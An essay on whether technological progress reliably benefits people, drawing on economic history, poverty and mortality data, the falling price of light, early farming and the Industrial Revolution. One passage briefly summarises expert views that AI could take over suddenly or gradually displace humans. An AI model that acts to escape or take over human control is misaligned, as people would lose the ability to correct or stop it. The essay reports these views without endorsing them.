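# Does Technological Progress Reliably Benefit People, and Does Competition Drive It Beyond Human Control?

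## What does it mean to say that technology benefits people?

Technology is the stock of tools and methods, such as ploughs, vaccines, power stations and computer programs, that people use to achieve their goals. Some writers extend the term to institutions such as markets and courts, which people also invent and use. Techno-optimism is the belief that the growth of technology makes human life better. An opposing worry, nearly as old, is that inventions spread because they bring profit or power to whoever adopts them, and that people may end up living with technologies that few would have chosen and nobody can withdraw.

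In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher finds that optimism about technology is common in industry and policy, but that academics tend to distrust it. He opens with an example from Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon. When a journalist asked Bezos in 2019 what people could do about climate change, he replied that "you can invent your way out of any box". The remark could be a summary of the past, a theory of how invention works or a promise about the future, and each needs different evidence.

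### Three versions of the claim

As a summary of the past, "technology benefits people" means that technology has, on average, left people better off so far (the average claim). Records of income, lifespan and disease are direct evidence on whether this is true. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Danaher treats as the model case, argues from such records over the past 250 to 300 years.

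The mechanism claim adds that something about the way people invent, sell and adopt things tends to make technology helpful. For instance, customers stop paying for goods that disappoint them, and voters remove governments that let factories poison a river. An upward trend is not enough to establish this claim, which also requires evidence of what sustains the trend.

The claim that technology reliably benefits people is stronger still. It means that people can count on new technology to leave them better off. This applies to future inventions as well as past ones, including inventions unlike any before them.

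One of these claims can be accepted without the others. The average claim could be true through luck, or because of conditions that no longer hold. A mechanism that prevents most harms can still miss the rare invention that does enormous harm. Anyone who infers the reliability claim from a good record therefore needs to argue that some mechanism produced that record and will keep working for the technology in question.

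Danaher defines optimism as the view that the good prevails over the bad by some distance. He separates optimism about the present from optimism about the future, since a person can think life is wonderful now but about to get much worse. An optimist about the future may think a good outcome is certain, probable or merely possible. A techno-optimist has to defend four premises: what the facts are or will be, which values should be used to judge them, that the good outweighs the bad by those values, and that technology plays a key part in making it so. The claim that technology reliably benefits people doesn't require a good outcome to be certain, but it requires much more than a possibility.

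In his reply to Danaher, Peter Königs distinguishes between technology making the world better and making it good. Danaher prefers the second test. He points out that a miserable world in which everyone got an extra ice cream each week would be better but still miserable. The claim that technology reliably benefits people only has to pass the first, easier test, because it is only about whether people end up better off. Danaher objects that the answer then depends on what their situation is compared with.

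### Better off for whom, and compared with what?

In a hypothetical valley, 1,000 households each earn $20,000 a year, 200 of them by weaving at home. Mill owners build a dam and install water-powered looms. Cheap cloth and new trade raise the income of each of the other 800 households by $5,000 a year, while each weaving household loses $12,000. The last column of the table adds a levy of $3,000 on every household that gained, which is just enough to cover the weavers' losses.

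| Yearly income | Before the looms | With the looms | With looms and levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 other households | $20,000 | $25,000 | $22,000 |
| 200 weaving households | $20,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Average | $20,000 | $21,600 | $21,600 |

Without the levy, the looms raise average income by 8 percent and a large majority would vote for them, but a fifth of the valley loses 60 percent of its income. With the levy, nobody loses and most people still gain. Average income is exactly the same in both cases, so someone who looks only at the average can't tell them apart. The looms are also the same, and the only difference is the institution around them, the levy. The middle column is therefore a mixed result compared with having no looms, but its harm to 200 families is needless because the levy in the right-hand column prevents it.

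Whether a technology has benefited people also depends on the period considered. Suppose the weavers' children grow up to earn $25,000 like everyone else. After fifty years, every family in the valley is better off than it was at the start. But in the first twenty years, the people who lost their living did not get it back, and some of them died poor.

Suppose the dam has a one in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and destroying the valley, and a household's total loss, including lives, is valued at $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000 per household per year, less than the average gain of $1,600, so the looms still produce a net gain on average. Over a century, though, the chance of a burst is about 9.5 percent. The valley also has a 95 percent chance of going fifty years without one, so the residents would learn very little about the danger from a fifty-year record with no bursts. An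 insurer covering thousands of valleys can rely on expected losses, but people who have only one valley have reason to want more than a favorable average.

All of this measures benefit in money. The looms might raise incomes while cotton dust shortens lives, or while weavers lose the freedom to set their own hours. Reported wellbeing, meaning people's own rating of their lives, could change differently from income, health or freedom. Danaher discusses an objection, raised by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, that people adapt to each new comfort and end up no more satisfied than before. Danaher answers that adaptation mainly affects satisfaction, and that an extra decade of life or one fewer deadly disease is worth having even for someone who has stopped noticing it. That seems right, and it limits the objection to one of several measures of benefit.

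Optimists often respond to disputes over measures by citing many of them, so that whatever a critic values has improved. Danaher calls this strategy "pluralistic overwhelm", and it is powerful when all the measures improve together for the same people. Even then, the unit of counting can mislead. The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams; by 2011 a can weighed 12.75 grams. Optimists cite this as evidence that technology lets people do more with less. Critics reply that total use of a material often rises while the amount per item falls. Using about seven times as many cans would cancel the whole saving in metal.

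### From Condorcet to Andreessen

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, was an early and very confident defender of the reliability claim. His *Sketch* of the progress of the human mind appeared in 1795, a year after his death. The historian Keith Baker, in *On Condorcet's "Sketch"* (2004), calls it perhaps the most influential formulation of the idea of progress ever written, and notes that Condorcet wrote it hastily, in hiding. In its opening pages (*Introducing Philosophical History*), Condorcet held that human perfectibility is "absolutely indefinite" and that its progress may go faster or slower but can "never be retrograde". He allowed an exception for a natural upheaval of the globe or the solar system that would rob people of their faculties and resources, but not for a disaster that people cause by their own inventions.

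Condorcet's final chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, argues that a philosopher may forecast humanity's destiny from its history, just as scientists predict from past regularities. Here he moves openly from the average claim to the reliability claim. He also hoped for equality between nations and within them, and proposed pooled savings funds to support the old, the widowed and the orphaned. Yet he expected that some of the peoples he called savage might "wholly disappear" as Europeans advanced, and he did not count this against the forecast, so the idea of progress had a problem from the start over who counts as "people".

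Jean-Jacques Rousseau had dissented decades earlier. The Academy of Dijon offered a prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals, and Rousseau won it with *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts* (1750), which argued that they had corrupted them. He contrasted Egypt, Athens, Rome and Constantinople, learned societies that fell into vice and then under foreign rule, with the virtuous simplicity of Sparta and the early Persians. This is weak evidence, because Rousseau picked the cases and the fall of a learned empire does not show that learning caused it. His choice of measure has lasted better. He judged societies by their virtue and liberty, and wrote that the arts and sciences spread garlands of flowers over iron chains. By those standards, a people can become more comfortable and still be worse off.

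Later philosophers disagreed about whether progress was inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry, Hegel and Marx thought it was, and Marx traced it to a society's material and technological resources. Kant, on the reading the entry favours, thought progress was possible but not inevitable, and that it depended on people reasoning well under good institutions. World wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage later discredited the belief in inevitable progress. Most philosophers who defend the idea of progress today mean progress that is local and can be reversed.

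The confident view still has defenders outside philosophy. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, is one of the strongest statements of it. Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem, and gives as examples the Green Revolution against starvation and vaccines against pandemics. In his account, people benefit because buyers and sellers in a free market trade only if both gain, and because competition pushes prices down, which works like a pay rise for whoever buys the product. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture about 2 percent of the value they create, and infers that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He adds that markets make "natural selection work for us" and that the result is abundance for everyone. He counts the precautionary principle, the rule that people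 should hold back a technology until they have good evidence of its safety, among his enemies. He also argues that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

This argument has considerable merit. A firm that must please its customers has a constant reason to make useful things, even if its owners are not kind. But the Nordhaus figure describes how inventors and everyone else divide the value of an innovation. It does not measure how evenly the 98 percent is spread, or what harm the innovation does to people who never bought it. In the valley, cheap cloth could easily pass Andreessen's test while the weavers went hungry and lived below a dam that might not be safe.

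Other optimists attach conditions. Danaher concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, but that a modest form, which depends on what people do, may be defensible. He reasons that societies select ideas in several ways, none of which selects directly for the good. Markets select for profit, democracies for majority preference, scientists for replication and peer approval, and regulators for compliance with the rules. Each of these criteria partly overlaps with human benefit. The size of the overlap, and therefore the case for optimism, depends on how people design the institutions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also combines his hopes for AI with a programme of precautions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

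### Competition and control

Andreessen's argument from willing buyers and sellers leaves out everyone else. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The danger to a farmer below the dam who neither owns a loom nor buys cloth is an externality. The weavers' lost income is also an externality on this broad definition, although many economists reserve the word for effects that do not work through prices. Externalities can also be good, as when a child's vaccination protects the neighbours.

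Sometimes the people making the decisions harm themselves too. Suppose two mills share the dam and each owner chooses whether to pay for upkeep. Whatever the other does, an owner saves more by not paying than he loses in added risk to his own mill. So neither pays, even if neither is stupid or wicked, and both end up worse off than if both had paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated.

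Natural selection can produce the same kind of result without any calculation. In natural selection, variants that copy themselves, or that others copy, become more common. This requires variation (some mills spend on upkeep and some do not), inheritance (new mills take over the habits of existing ones) and unequal success (mills with one habit expand or attract imitators faster than mills with the other). If neglecting upkeep makes cloth cheaper, and the dam holds for the time being, neglect spreads. Biologists first described the process in living things, but it does not require genes, and the variants that spread need not benefit people. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria spread in hospitals in the same way, and they harm patients. Whether selection "works for us", in Andreessen's phrase, depends on what makes a variant spread.

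A society that dislikes the result can still step in if it has kept the means to do so. Human control is people's practical ability to decide what a technology does, to correct it and to stop it. People can benefit from a technology without controlling it. A valley that has burned its hand looms and lives on mill wages may be rich but unable to drain the dam. Andreessen grants that machines take some choices away from people, but thinks the freedom that abundance brings more than makes up for it. This trade is riskier than it sounds, because people also need control to fix it if it turns out badly. Friedrich Hayek, an economist on whom Andreessen draws, doubted that people ever had control on the largest scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he says that human reason can neither predict "nor deliberately shape its own future".

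AI has made this question pressing, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) finds that experts are divided over it. Some expect the first state or company with vastly superhuman AI to dominate all the others. This view assumes that its operators can control the system. Others expect humanity to lose control, through a sudden takeover or a gradual handover of economic, political and social roles, and to face extinction or permanent disempowerment. A third group expects AI to replace people in much of their work without any such upheaval.

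The rival to the reliability claim is that competition spreads whatever wins, which need not help anyone outside the contest, or even the winners. Firms compete for customers and investors, states compete for security, and developers keep and copy whichever AI systems perform best. A mill owner who insists on a sound dam while rivals build cheap ones must copy them or close, and the sound dam disappears either way. For long stretches, what won also helped people, because firms had to please buyers and find willing workers, and states needed healthy citizens to tax and enlist. People who make this argument credit that overlap for technology's good record and see no guarantee that it will last. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which he treats as variants under selection. If the argument is right, people could foresee each step, dislike where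 the steps were leading, and still take them.

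## How much have past technologies improved human life?

The optimists' best evidence is the fall in child mortality since about 1800. At that time, more than four in ten newborns died before their fifth birthday, and even in the best-off countries one in three did, according to Our World in Data, a research group that compiles long-run statistics. The UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. With roughly 130 million births a year, about four children in a hundred now die before the age of five. At the 1800 rate, more than 50 million would die each year.

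Adults live longer too. Life expectancy is the average age that newborns would reach if they faced a given year's death rates all their lives. In 1800, no region had a life expectancy above 40, according to Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy*. Our World in Data puts the world average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. Child deaths pull down the early numbers, but the risk of dying has fallen at every age. Covid-19 caused only a short dip. The World Health Organization's newest estimates, reported in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026), are 73.4 years for 2019 and 73.3 for 2023. The years people spend in good health have recovered more slowly, to 62.8, so the average life still includes more than ten years of poor health.

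World income per person rose about fourteenfold between 1820 and 2018, from around $1,100 to around $15,000 a year in 2011 prices, according to the Maddison Project, a database of historical national accounts. This average could rise without the poor gaining, so poverty is the better test. In *Global extreme poverty*, the economic historian Michail Moatsos counts people as extremely poor if they cannot afford a tiny space to live, some heating and enough food to avoid malnutrition. By that standard, 76 percent of the world's people were extremely poor in 1820 and 10 percent were in 2018.

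The number of people living above the extreme poverty line rose from about 240 million in 1820 to nearly 7 billion in 2018. The number below it was almost the same in 2018 (764 million) as in 1820 (757 million), after peaking at 2 billion in 1995. Pessimists sometimes quote only the number below the line, as if nothing had improved.

The early figures are unreliable. Moatsos gives every region's data for 1820 and 1870 the lowest of four quality grades. In *Extreme poverty isn’t natural, it’s created*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel objects that estimates based on national income exaggerate past poverty. He cites work by the economist Robert Allen that puts extreme poverty in the United States in 1820 close to zero. Moatsos, who adapts Allen's method, gets 52 percent. Such a large gap for one country makes the exact world figure for 1820 unreliable. The timing of the decline is also in dispute.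 According to the basic-needs figures in ZNetwork's *New data on global poverty*, the number of extremely poor people rose from 1.01 billion in 1980 to 1.20 billion in 2011, though their share of the world's population fell by almost six percentage points.

Poverty also fell at very different times in different places. In Moatsos's estimates, South and Southeast Asia started out slightly less poor than Western Europe, with 69 percent of people in poverty compared with 73 percent. By 1950, Western Europe's rate had fallen to 21 percent. The rate in South and Southeast Asia was 71 percent in 1953, even though British India had acquired railways, telegraphs and steam-powered mills over the preceding century.

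The big fall in poverty in Asia came later. Since 1990 the number of people living on less than $3 a day has dropped from 2.3 billion to 811 million, which the World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes mostly to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. But the share of people under that line has not changed since 2019, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), and 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued. In *Extreme Poverty*, Mahler (2026) projects that the share will rise from about 10 percent to about 15 percent by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths. He counts 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 percent by then, and all but ten of them suffer from war, corruption or bad economic management. New inventions kept coming during these years, so a shortage of them does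 not explain the stall well.

### The price of light

Measures of real income depend on price statistics, which account poorly for new products. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, showed the extent of this problem using the example of light after dark, which people have always wanted.

Nordhaus began by burning 20 pounds of wood and recording the glow with a light meter, then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp, as the economist Tim Harford describes in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He measured the light from each fuel in lumen-hours. (A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it produces about 13 lumen-hours in one hour.) He used the cost of the fuel to work out the price of a lumen-hour, then used wages to convert that price into hours of work. This lets him compare ancient Babylon with modern America without converting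 currencies.

A Stone Age family had to work 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, to produce 1,000 lumen-hours of light, according to HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*. A modern bulb gives off that much in 54 minutes. Harford rounds the labour to a 60-hour week and tracks how much light the same week of work bought in later periods. His figure for candles is one candle burning for 2 hours 20 minutes every evening for a year, which the table converts to time under a modern bulb.

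| Source of light | What 60 hours of work bought, as light from a modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
| Ordinary bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent, early 1990s | 52 years |

The price falls by a factor of about 500,000 from top to bottom, and nearly all of the drop is recent. In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus called the improvements between Babylonian times and about 1800 "very modest". British data collected by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson show the same pattern. Our World in Data's *Light at night* reports that a kilowatt-hour of energy gave 30 lumen-hours of light in 1700 and 25,000 in 2000.

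An official price index misses most of this. It follows the price of candles while people buy candles and the price of electricity once they buy electricity, but it doesn't record that the switch made light far cheaper. If statisticians have missed similar gains in travel, medicine and communication, real incomes have grown by more than the fourteenfold in the standard series. This strongly supports the optimists. Light is an extreme case, though. A haircut or an hour of nursing takes about as much labour as it did in 1800, so the factor of 500,000 for light doesn't apply to the cost of living as a whole.

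### How the savings reached buyers

Competition can explain why inventors passed on the savings from better lighting without setting out to. Suppose every lamp maker can produce a lamp for $10 and sells it for about that. One firm finds a way to make it for $6. It could keep charging nearly $10 and take the difference as profit, but it can win its rivals' customers by charging $9. The rivals then have to copy the method or find another. As they do, each has a reason to undercut the others, so the price falls towards $6 and customers get almost the whole saving.

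Nordhaus applied this account to the whole American economy in a 2004 study, which the NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises for general readers. His estimate depends on the share of a cost saving that the innovating firm keeps at first and how fast rivals reduce that share. He could not observe either for individual inventions, so he inferred the initial share from national data for 1948 to 2001. If firms had kept most of what they saved, profits would have risen sharply whenever productivity grew quickly. Profits rose only slightly, because prices fell nearly as much as costs.

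Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the savings they create, and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year. In the lamp example, the innovator first keeps 28 cents of the $4 saving on each lamp. Ten years later it keeps 3 cents, and buyers still save almost the full $4. If each future year counts for about 9 percent less than the one before, the innovator's share of the total value is roughly 2.2 percent, which is Nordhaus's result. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

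Marc Andreessen bases his claim that innovation is philanthropic on this 2 percent figure. It is an average for one country over half a century, and it attributes all measured productivity growth to innovation, including growth that came from publicly funded research. It also complicates the case for leaving invention to markets, because a firm that keeps 2 percent of the value it creates will pass up many projects that would be well worth doing for everyone else. Economists usually cite this gap between private and public benefit as the reason for governments to pay for research.

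Still, competition clearly helped consumers, as optimists say it does. Electric light competed with gas and kerosene, and in Britain it became cheaper than gas only in the 1920s, according to Our World in Data. But in 1924 the world's leading bulb makers, including Osram and Philips, formed the Phoebus cartel to avoid competing with one another. They divided up markets, agreed that a household bulb should last 1,000 hours, when many had lasted 1,500 or more, and fined members whose bulbs lasted too long. A British government inquiry later accepted 1,000 hours as a fair compromise, since longer-lived bulbs waste electricity. However, if the members had thought 1,000 hours was the best compromise, they probably wouldn't have needed fines to enforce it.

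Buyers can also punish a bad product by not buying it again, if they notice it is bad. When they find out too late, someone else has to correct the mistake. In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its toxicity. It killed more than 100 people within weeks. No law required a safety test, so officials could seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, but they contained none. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

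That correction was quick because the deaths came soon after the dose, doctors could trace them to one product, and the victims' families could vote. But it was also local. In 2022, around 70 children died in the Gambia after taking imported cough syrups contaminated with the same poison and a closely related one. The danger had been known for 85 years, but the country had no laboratory that could test the medicines it imported.

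### What made people live longer?

Cheaper goods explain part of the fall in deaths, since better-fed people in warmer houses survive more illnesses. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston estimated how large that part was by plotting life expectancy against national income per person for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period people in richer countries lived longer, and extra income made the most difference in the poorest countries. But the whole curve rose over time, so a country in the 1960s had a much higher life expectancy than a country with the same real income in the 1930s.

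Preston then estimated how much life expectancy would have risen if countries had only moved along the old curve as they grew richer. That would have produced 10 to 25 percent of the actual gain between the 1930s and the 1960s. The other 75 to 90 percent came from factors other than a country's own income.

Technology accounts for a good deal of that remainder, through vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides against malarial mosquitoes. But the remainder also includes the effects of sewers, health campaigns, foreign aid and schools. Emmanuela Gakidou and colleagues estimated in 2010 that better education of women accounted for about half of the fall in child deaths between 1970 and 2009. They compared countries over time, so their estimate may include some of the effect of good government.

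Clean water shows why credit for improvements in human life is hard to divide between technology and government. David Cutler and Grant Miller calculated in 2005 that filtering and chlorinating water produced nearly half of the fall in deaths in major American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later corrected errors in the data, added more cities and found a much smaller effect. Whatever its true size, the gain from filtration required both the technology and a city government that taxed people to build the plant. The whole gain would disappear if either were missing, so each can be credited with all of it. Shares of credit can therefore add up to far more than 100 percent, and there is no single answer to how much of the gain was due to technology.

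In *The Great Escape* (2013), the economist Angus Deaton argues that knowledge has done the most to improve human life, above all the discovery that germs cause disease. He also shows that people gain from new knowledge unevenly at first. Until about 1750, English ducal families lived no longer than ordinary people because there was no effective protection for them to buy. The rich then got inoculation and other advances first, and a century later ducal families lived almost twenty years longer than ordinary people. Deaton uses China to warn against relying on economic growth to improve health. Infant deaths there fell fastest before the market reforms of around 1980 and more slowly once incomes began to rise rapidly.

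The claim that human life has improved on average holds up well, and technology was indispensable to that improvement. Competition between sellers explains why light became cheap, but it explains much less of the fall in deaths, because voters, officials and teachers decided who got the new knowledge and how soon.

### People and animals outside the bargain

Markets respond to people in proportion to what they can spend. Eflornithine cures the late stage of sleeping sickness, a disease of the rural African poor that is nearly always fatal without treatment. Its manufacturer stopped producing it for these patients in the 1990s because they could not pay. Then another company found that the drug slows the growth of women's facial hair and put it in a cream for the American market. Supplies for patients in Africa resumed in 2001, after Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization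 pressed for them.

Third parties are in a weaker position still, since they aren't customers. Leaded petrol sold well for decades while it poisoned people who never owned a car. Cheap light harms third parties too. According to Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), Jeff Tsao and coworkers at Sandia, an American national laboratory, found that people used so much more light as lamps improved that the extra demand cancelled nearly all the energy saved. Power stations kept burning fuel to meet that demand, and some of the damage from their carbon dioxide falls on people who have little electric light. The World Bank reports that the extremely poor contribute least to emissions and are the most vulnerable to climate change. It also reports that the share of people at high risk from climate hazards fell from one in three in 2010 to one in six in 2024, as more of them gained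 basic services and social protection. Growth both harms and protects these people, but they have little say in how much it does of each.

Competition can help or harm animals depending on what is cheap, and animals have no say in it. Kerosene undercut whale oil in lamps, and Nordhaus says in NPR's *The history of light* (2019) that it "lit the world and saved the whales". But whalers soon had steamships and explosive harpoons, and sold whale fat to makers of margarine and soap. Robert Rocha, Phillip Clapham and Yulia Ivashchenko estimated in 2014 that industrial whaling killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. About 760,000 were sperm whales, more than twice as many as whalers had taken in the previous two centuries.

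Chicken has become cheap in much the same way as light. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a breed of chicken from 1957 alongside a commercial breed from 2005, on the same feed. At eight weeks the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Shoppers, including poor ones, gained from the lower prices. But the newer birds often go lame because their legs cannot carry their weight. A farmer who went back to the 1957 breed would have to charge far more than competing farms.

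## When did a new technology leave most people worse off?

Farming seems to have made life worse at first. In the 1980s, archaeologists found that early farmers were often shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them and had more bone disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later studies have largely confirmed this. The likely causes are a narrower diet, famine when the few staple crops failed, and infections that spread in permanent settlements. Most people had lived by farming for thousands of years by 1800, and nearly all of the measured rise in health and income came after that.

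Adult height depends on genes, childhood diet and how often children fall ill. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review in which 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, found a decline in height. In South Asia, men became about 9 centimetres shorter, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. Tooth enamel also forms poorly while a child is starving or badly ill, and the defects are permanent. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* describes such defects from the period when farming emerged there.

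In some regions, however, height held steady or rose, including some where people took up wet rice. Ancestry also explains part of the fall in Europe. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that the height predicted from ancient DNA drops sharply with the arrival of farming, because European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 ancient skeletons with those predicted from their DNA. After correcting for ancestry in this way, early farmers were still nearly 4 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers, so poor food or illness in childhood probably accounts for some of the difference.

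Early farmers may also have worked harder for their food than foragers did. Their poor health alone doesn't show this, because they could have caught their diseases from crowding together with animals and one another even if farming was a productive way to get food, as the economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011). In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, Bowles (2011) compared figures on recent foragers and on recent farmers who used only hand tools. He counted all the work, including husking and grinding the grain and growing the part of the crop that rotted in storage or was kept for seed. The farmers got 1,041 kilocalories for an hour's work and the foragers 1,662. Allowing for bad harvests and for the months between planting and eating made the comparison slightly worse for farming.

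Bowles's data come from recent farmers and foragers, not the people who first switched to farming. Most of the known biases make farming look better relative to foraging, because recent farmers have metal tools and much better crops, while recent foragers live on the poor land that farmers left them. The bigger weakness is that the foraging average comes from a handful of groups whose results vary widely. Bowles cautiously concludes that the evidence does not fit the idea that the first farmers got more food for their work, and suggests they got less.

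### Why did farming spread?

A little farming can make sense even if foraging is better on average. Suppose a family gets 3,000 kilocalories an hour from hunting but only 700 from digging up small roots. It gains by replacing the digging with a garden that yields 1,000 an hour. But it has no reason to give up hunting, so this reasoning explains gardens much better than villages that lived almost entirely on grain.

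One explanation for those villages is that farming let populations grow. Settled mothers can have babies closer together than foragers, who move often and have to carry small children. Farmland also feeds more people per hectare. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports both smaller bodies and growing populations among the same early farmers of the central Mediterranean, as this explanation predicts.

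Bowles later put more weight on property, as WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) describes. Foragers commonly share what they catch, but few people would clear and plant a field if anyone could take the harvest. Farming therefore suited groups that let a family keep its crops and animals. War is a third possibility. Stored grain and livestock attract looters, so farmers had reason to arm themselves, and with their greater numbers they could then take their neighbours' land. These explanations are compatible, and none requires farmers to have eaten better than foragers.

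### How more food became more people

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus explained how people could produce more food and end up no better fed. Suppose 1,000 people live on a plain and each harvest 10 sacks of grain a year, just enough for births to match deaths. A better crop then doubles the harvest. More children survive, but the land stays the same size, so the extra people have to work poorer soil or crowd onto the old fields. In this example, each doubling of the population cuts the harvest per person by about 30 percent.

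| Stage | People | Sacks per person | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old crop | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Better crop, at first | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Population has doubled | 2,000 | 14 | 28,000 |
| Population has doubled again | 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 |

The plain now produces four times as much grain, and everyone eats as much as before. For people to end up worse off, something must also lower the standard of living at which the population stops growing. Settled life could do that by making children easier to raise. If the population keeps growing until each person has only 8 sacks, it reaches 6,250. By then nobody can go back, because the old crop would give that many people only 4 sacks each. Some early farmers returned to foraging, according to *Spread of the cycles*, but this was much easier while there were few of them.

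*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) models the real wage in England as W = (1 − α)A(Z/L)^α, where A is productivity, Z is the amount of land, L is the number of workers and α is how strongly crowding lowers pay. (The grain table follows the same rule with α equal to one half.) Plague halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown much in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more.

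In the same study, a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. At that rate, the first doubling of the population on the plain would take between about 120 and 230 years. If early farming populations responded as slowly, several generations could have enjoyed a better crop before the gain disappeared, and the harm would have fallen on descendants who had not chosen the crop.

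### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent from 1780 to 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. He estimates that from 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

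Allen thinks this happened because the new machines made capital scarce. Every new mill hand needed a place at a machine and somewhere to live in town, and owners could not easily use more labour in place of buildings and equipment. The return on capital roughly doubled, to above 20 percent a year, and profits' share of national income also doubled. Owners reinvested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology. From then on, higher productivity raised wages.

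In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes much of this. He corrects Allen's output figure and points out that Allen's own price index gives a larger wage gain. Other historians have built quite different wage series.

| Change in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | +46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | +39% |
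| Real wages, Allen's headline figure | +12% |
| Real wages, same pay data with Allen's price index | +18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% |
| Real wages, Clark | +46.5% |

Gregory Clark's estimate would mean that wage growth never paused. Allen answers that Clark's price index is worse than the older one in some respects, and that wages pause for a while even in Clark's series. Crafts, who does not share Allen's conclusion, also sees no good reason to prefer Clark's pay data. In *Unreal Wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate incomes from the pay of men on annual contracts, and argue that earlier historians underestimated how many days people worked during the Industrial Revolution. Some of the extra income they find was therefore pay for extra work.

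Crafts also argues that the workers' share of national income hardly changed, from 61 percent in 1770 to 56 percent in 1800 and 59 percent in 1840. A steady share is compatible with slow growth in living standards because workers mostly bought goods they didn't make. If a mill's cloth halves in price while bread stays the same, a spinner can receive the same share of the mill's revenue and still find bread hard to afford. Profits grew in Crafts's figures, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

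Population growth may also have held wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that it did, much as it had after the plague. Allen partly agrees, because wages nearly keep up with output when he removes population growth from his simulation. But he also notes that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly. Bouscasse and colleagues respond that coal and steam had made land less important by then, so extra people no longer lowered wages as much.

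The most useful figure for optimists is Crafts's estimate that, in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. Real wages instead rose by 12 percent over that period. If he is right, technology probably prevented a serious fall in British workers' pay, even though their gains were small.

Robert Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, goes further and rejects the claim that workers waited fifty years for higher wages. He blames war debt and bad harvests, and says productivity grew too slowly for there to be much to share. This is a fair defence of factory owners against the charge of taking all the gains, but it does not show that the wait was shorter. In the series Crafts uses, real earnings were only 14 percent higher in 1830 than in 1770.

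### Towns and weavers

None of the estimates in the table show average pay falling over these decades, so "worse off" has to refer to something other than pay, or to particular people. Health is the main candidate. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* puts life expectancy in the 1810s at 32.5 years in large towns and 43.3 in the countryside. By the 1860s it had risen to 33.0 in large towns and 46.5 in the countryside, but the figure for England and Wales as a whole had only gone from 41.1 to 41.2. Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, but the overall figure barely changed because so many more people now lived in large towns, where people died younger. Manchester, for example, grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871.

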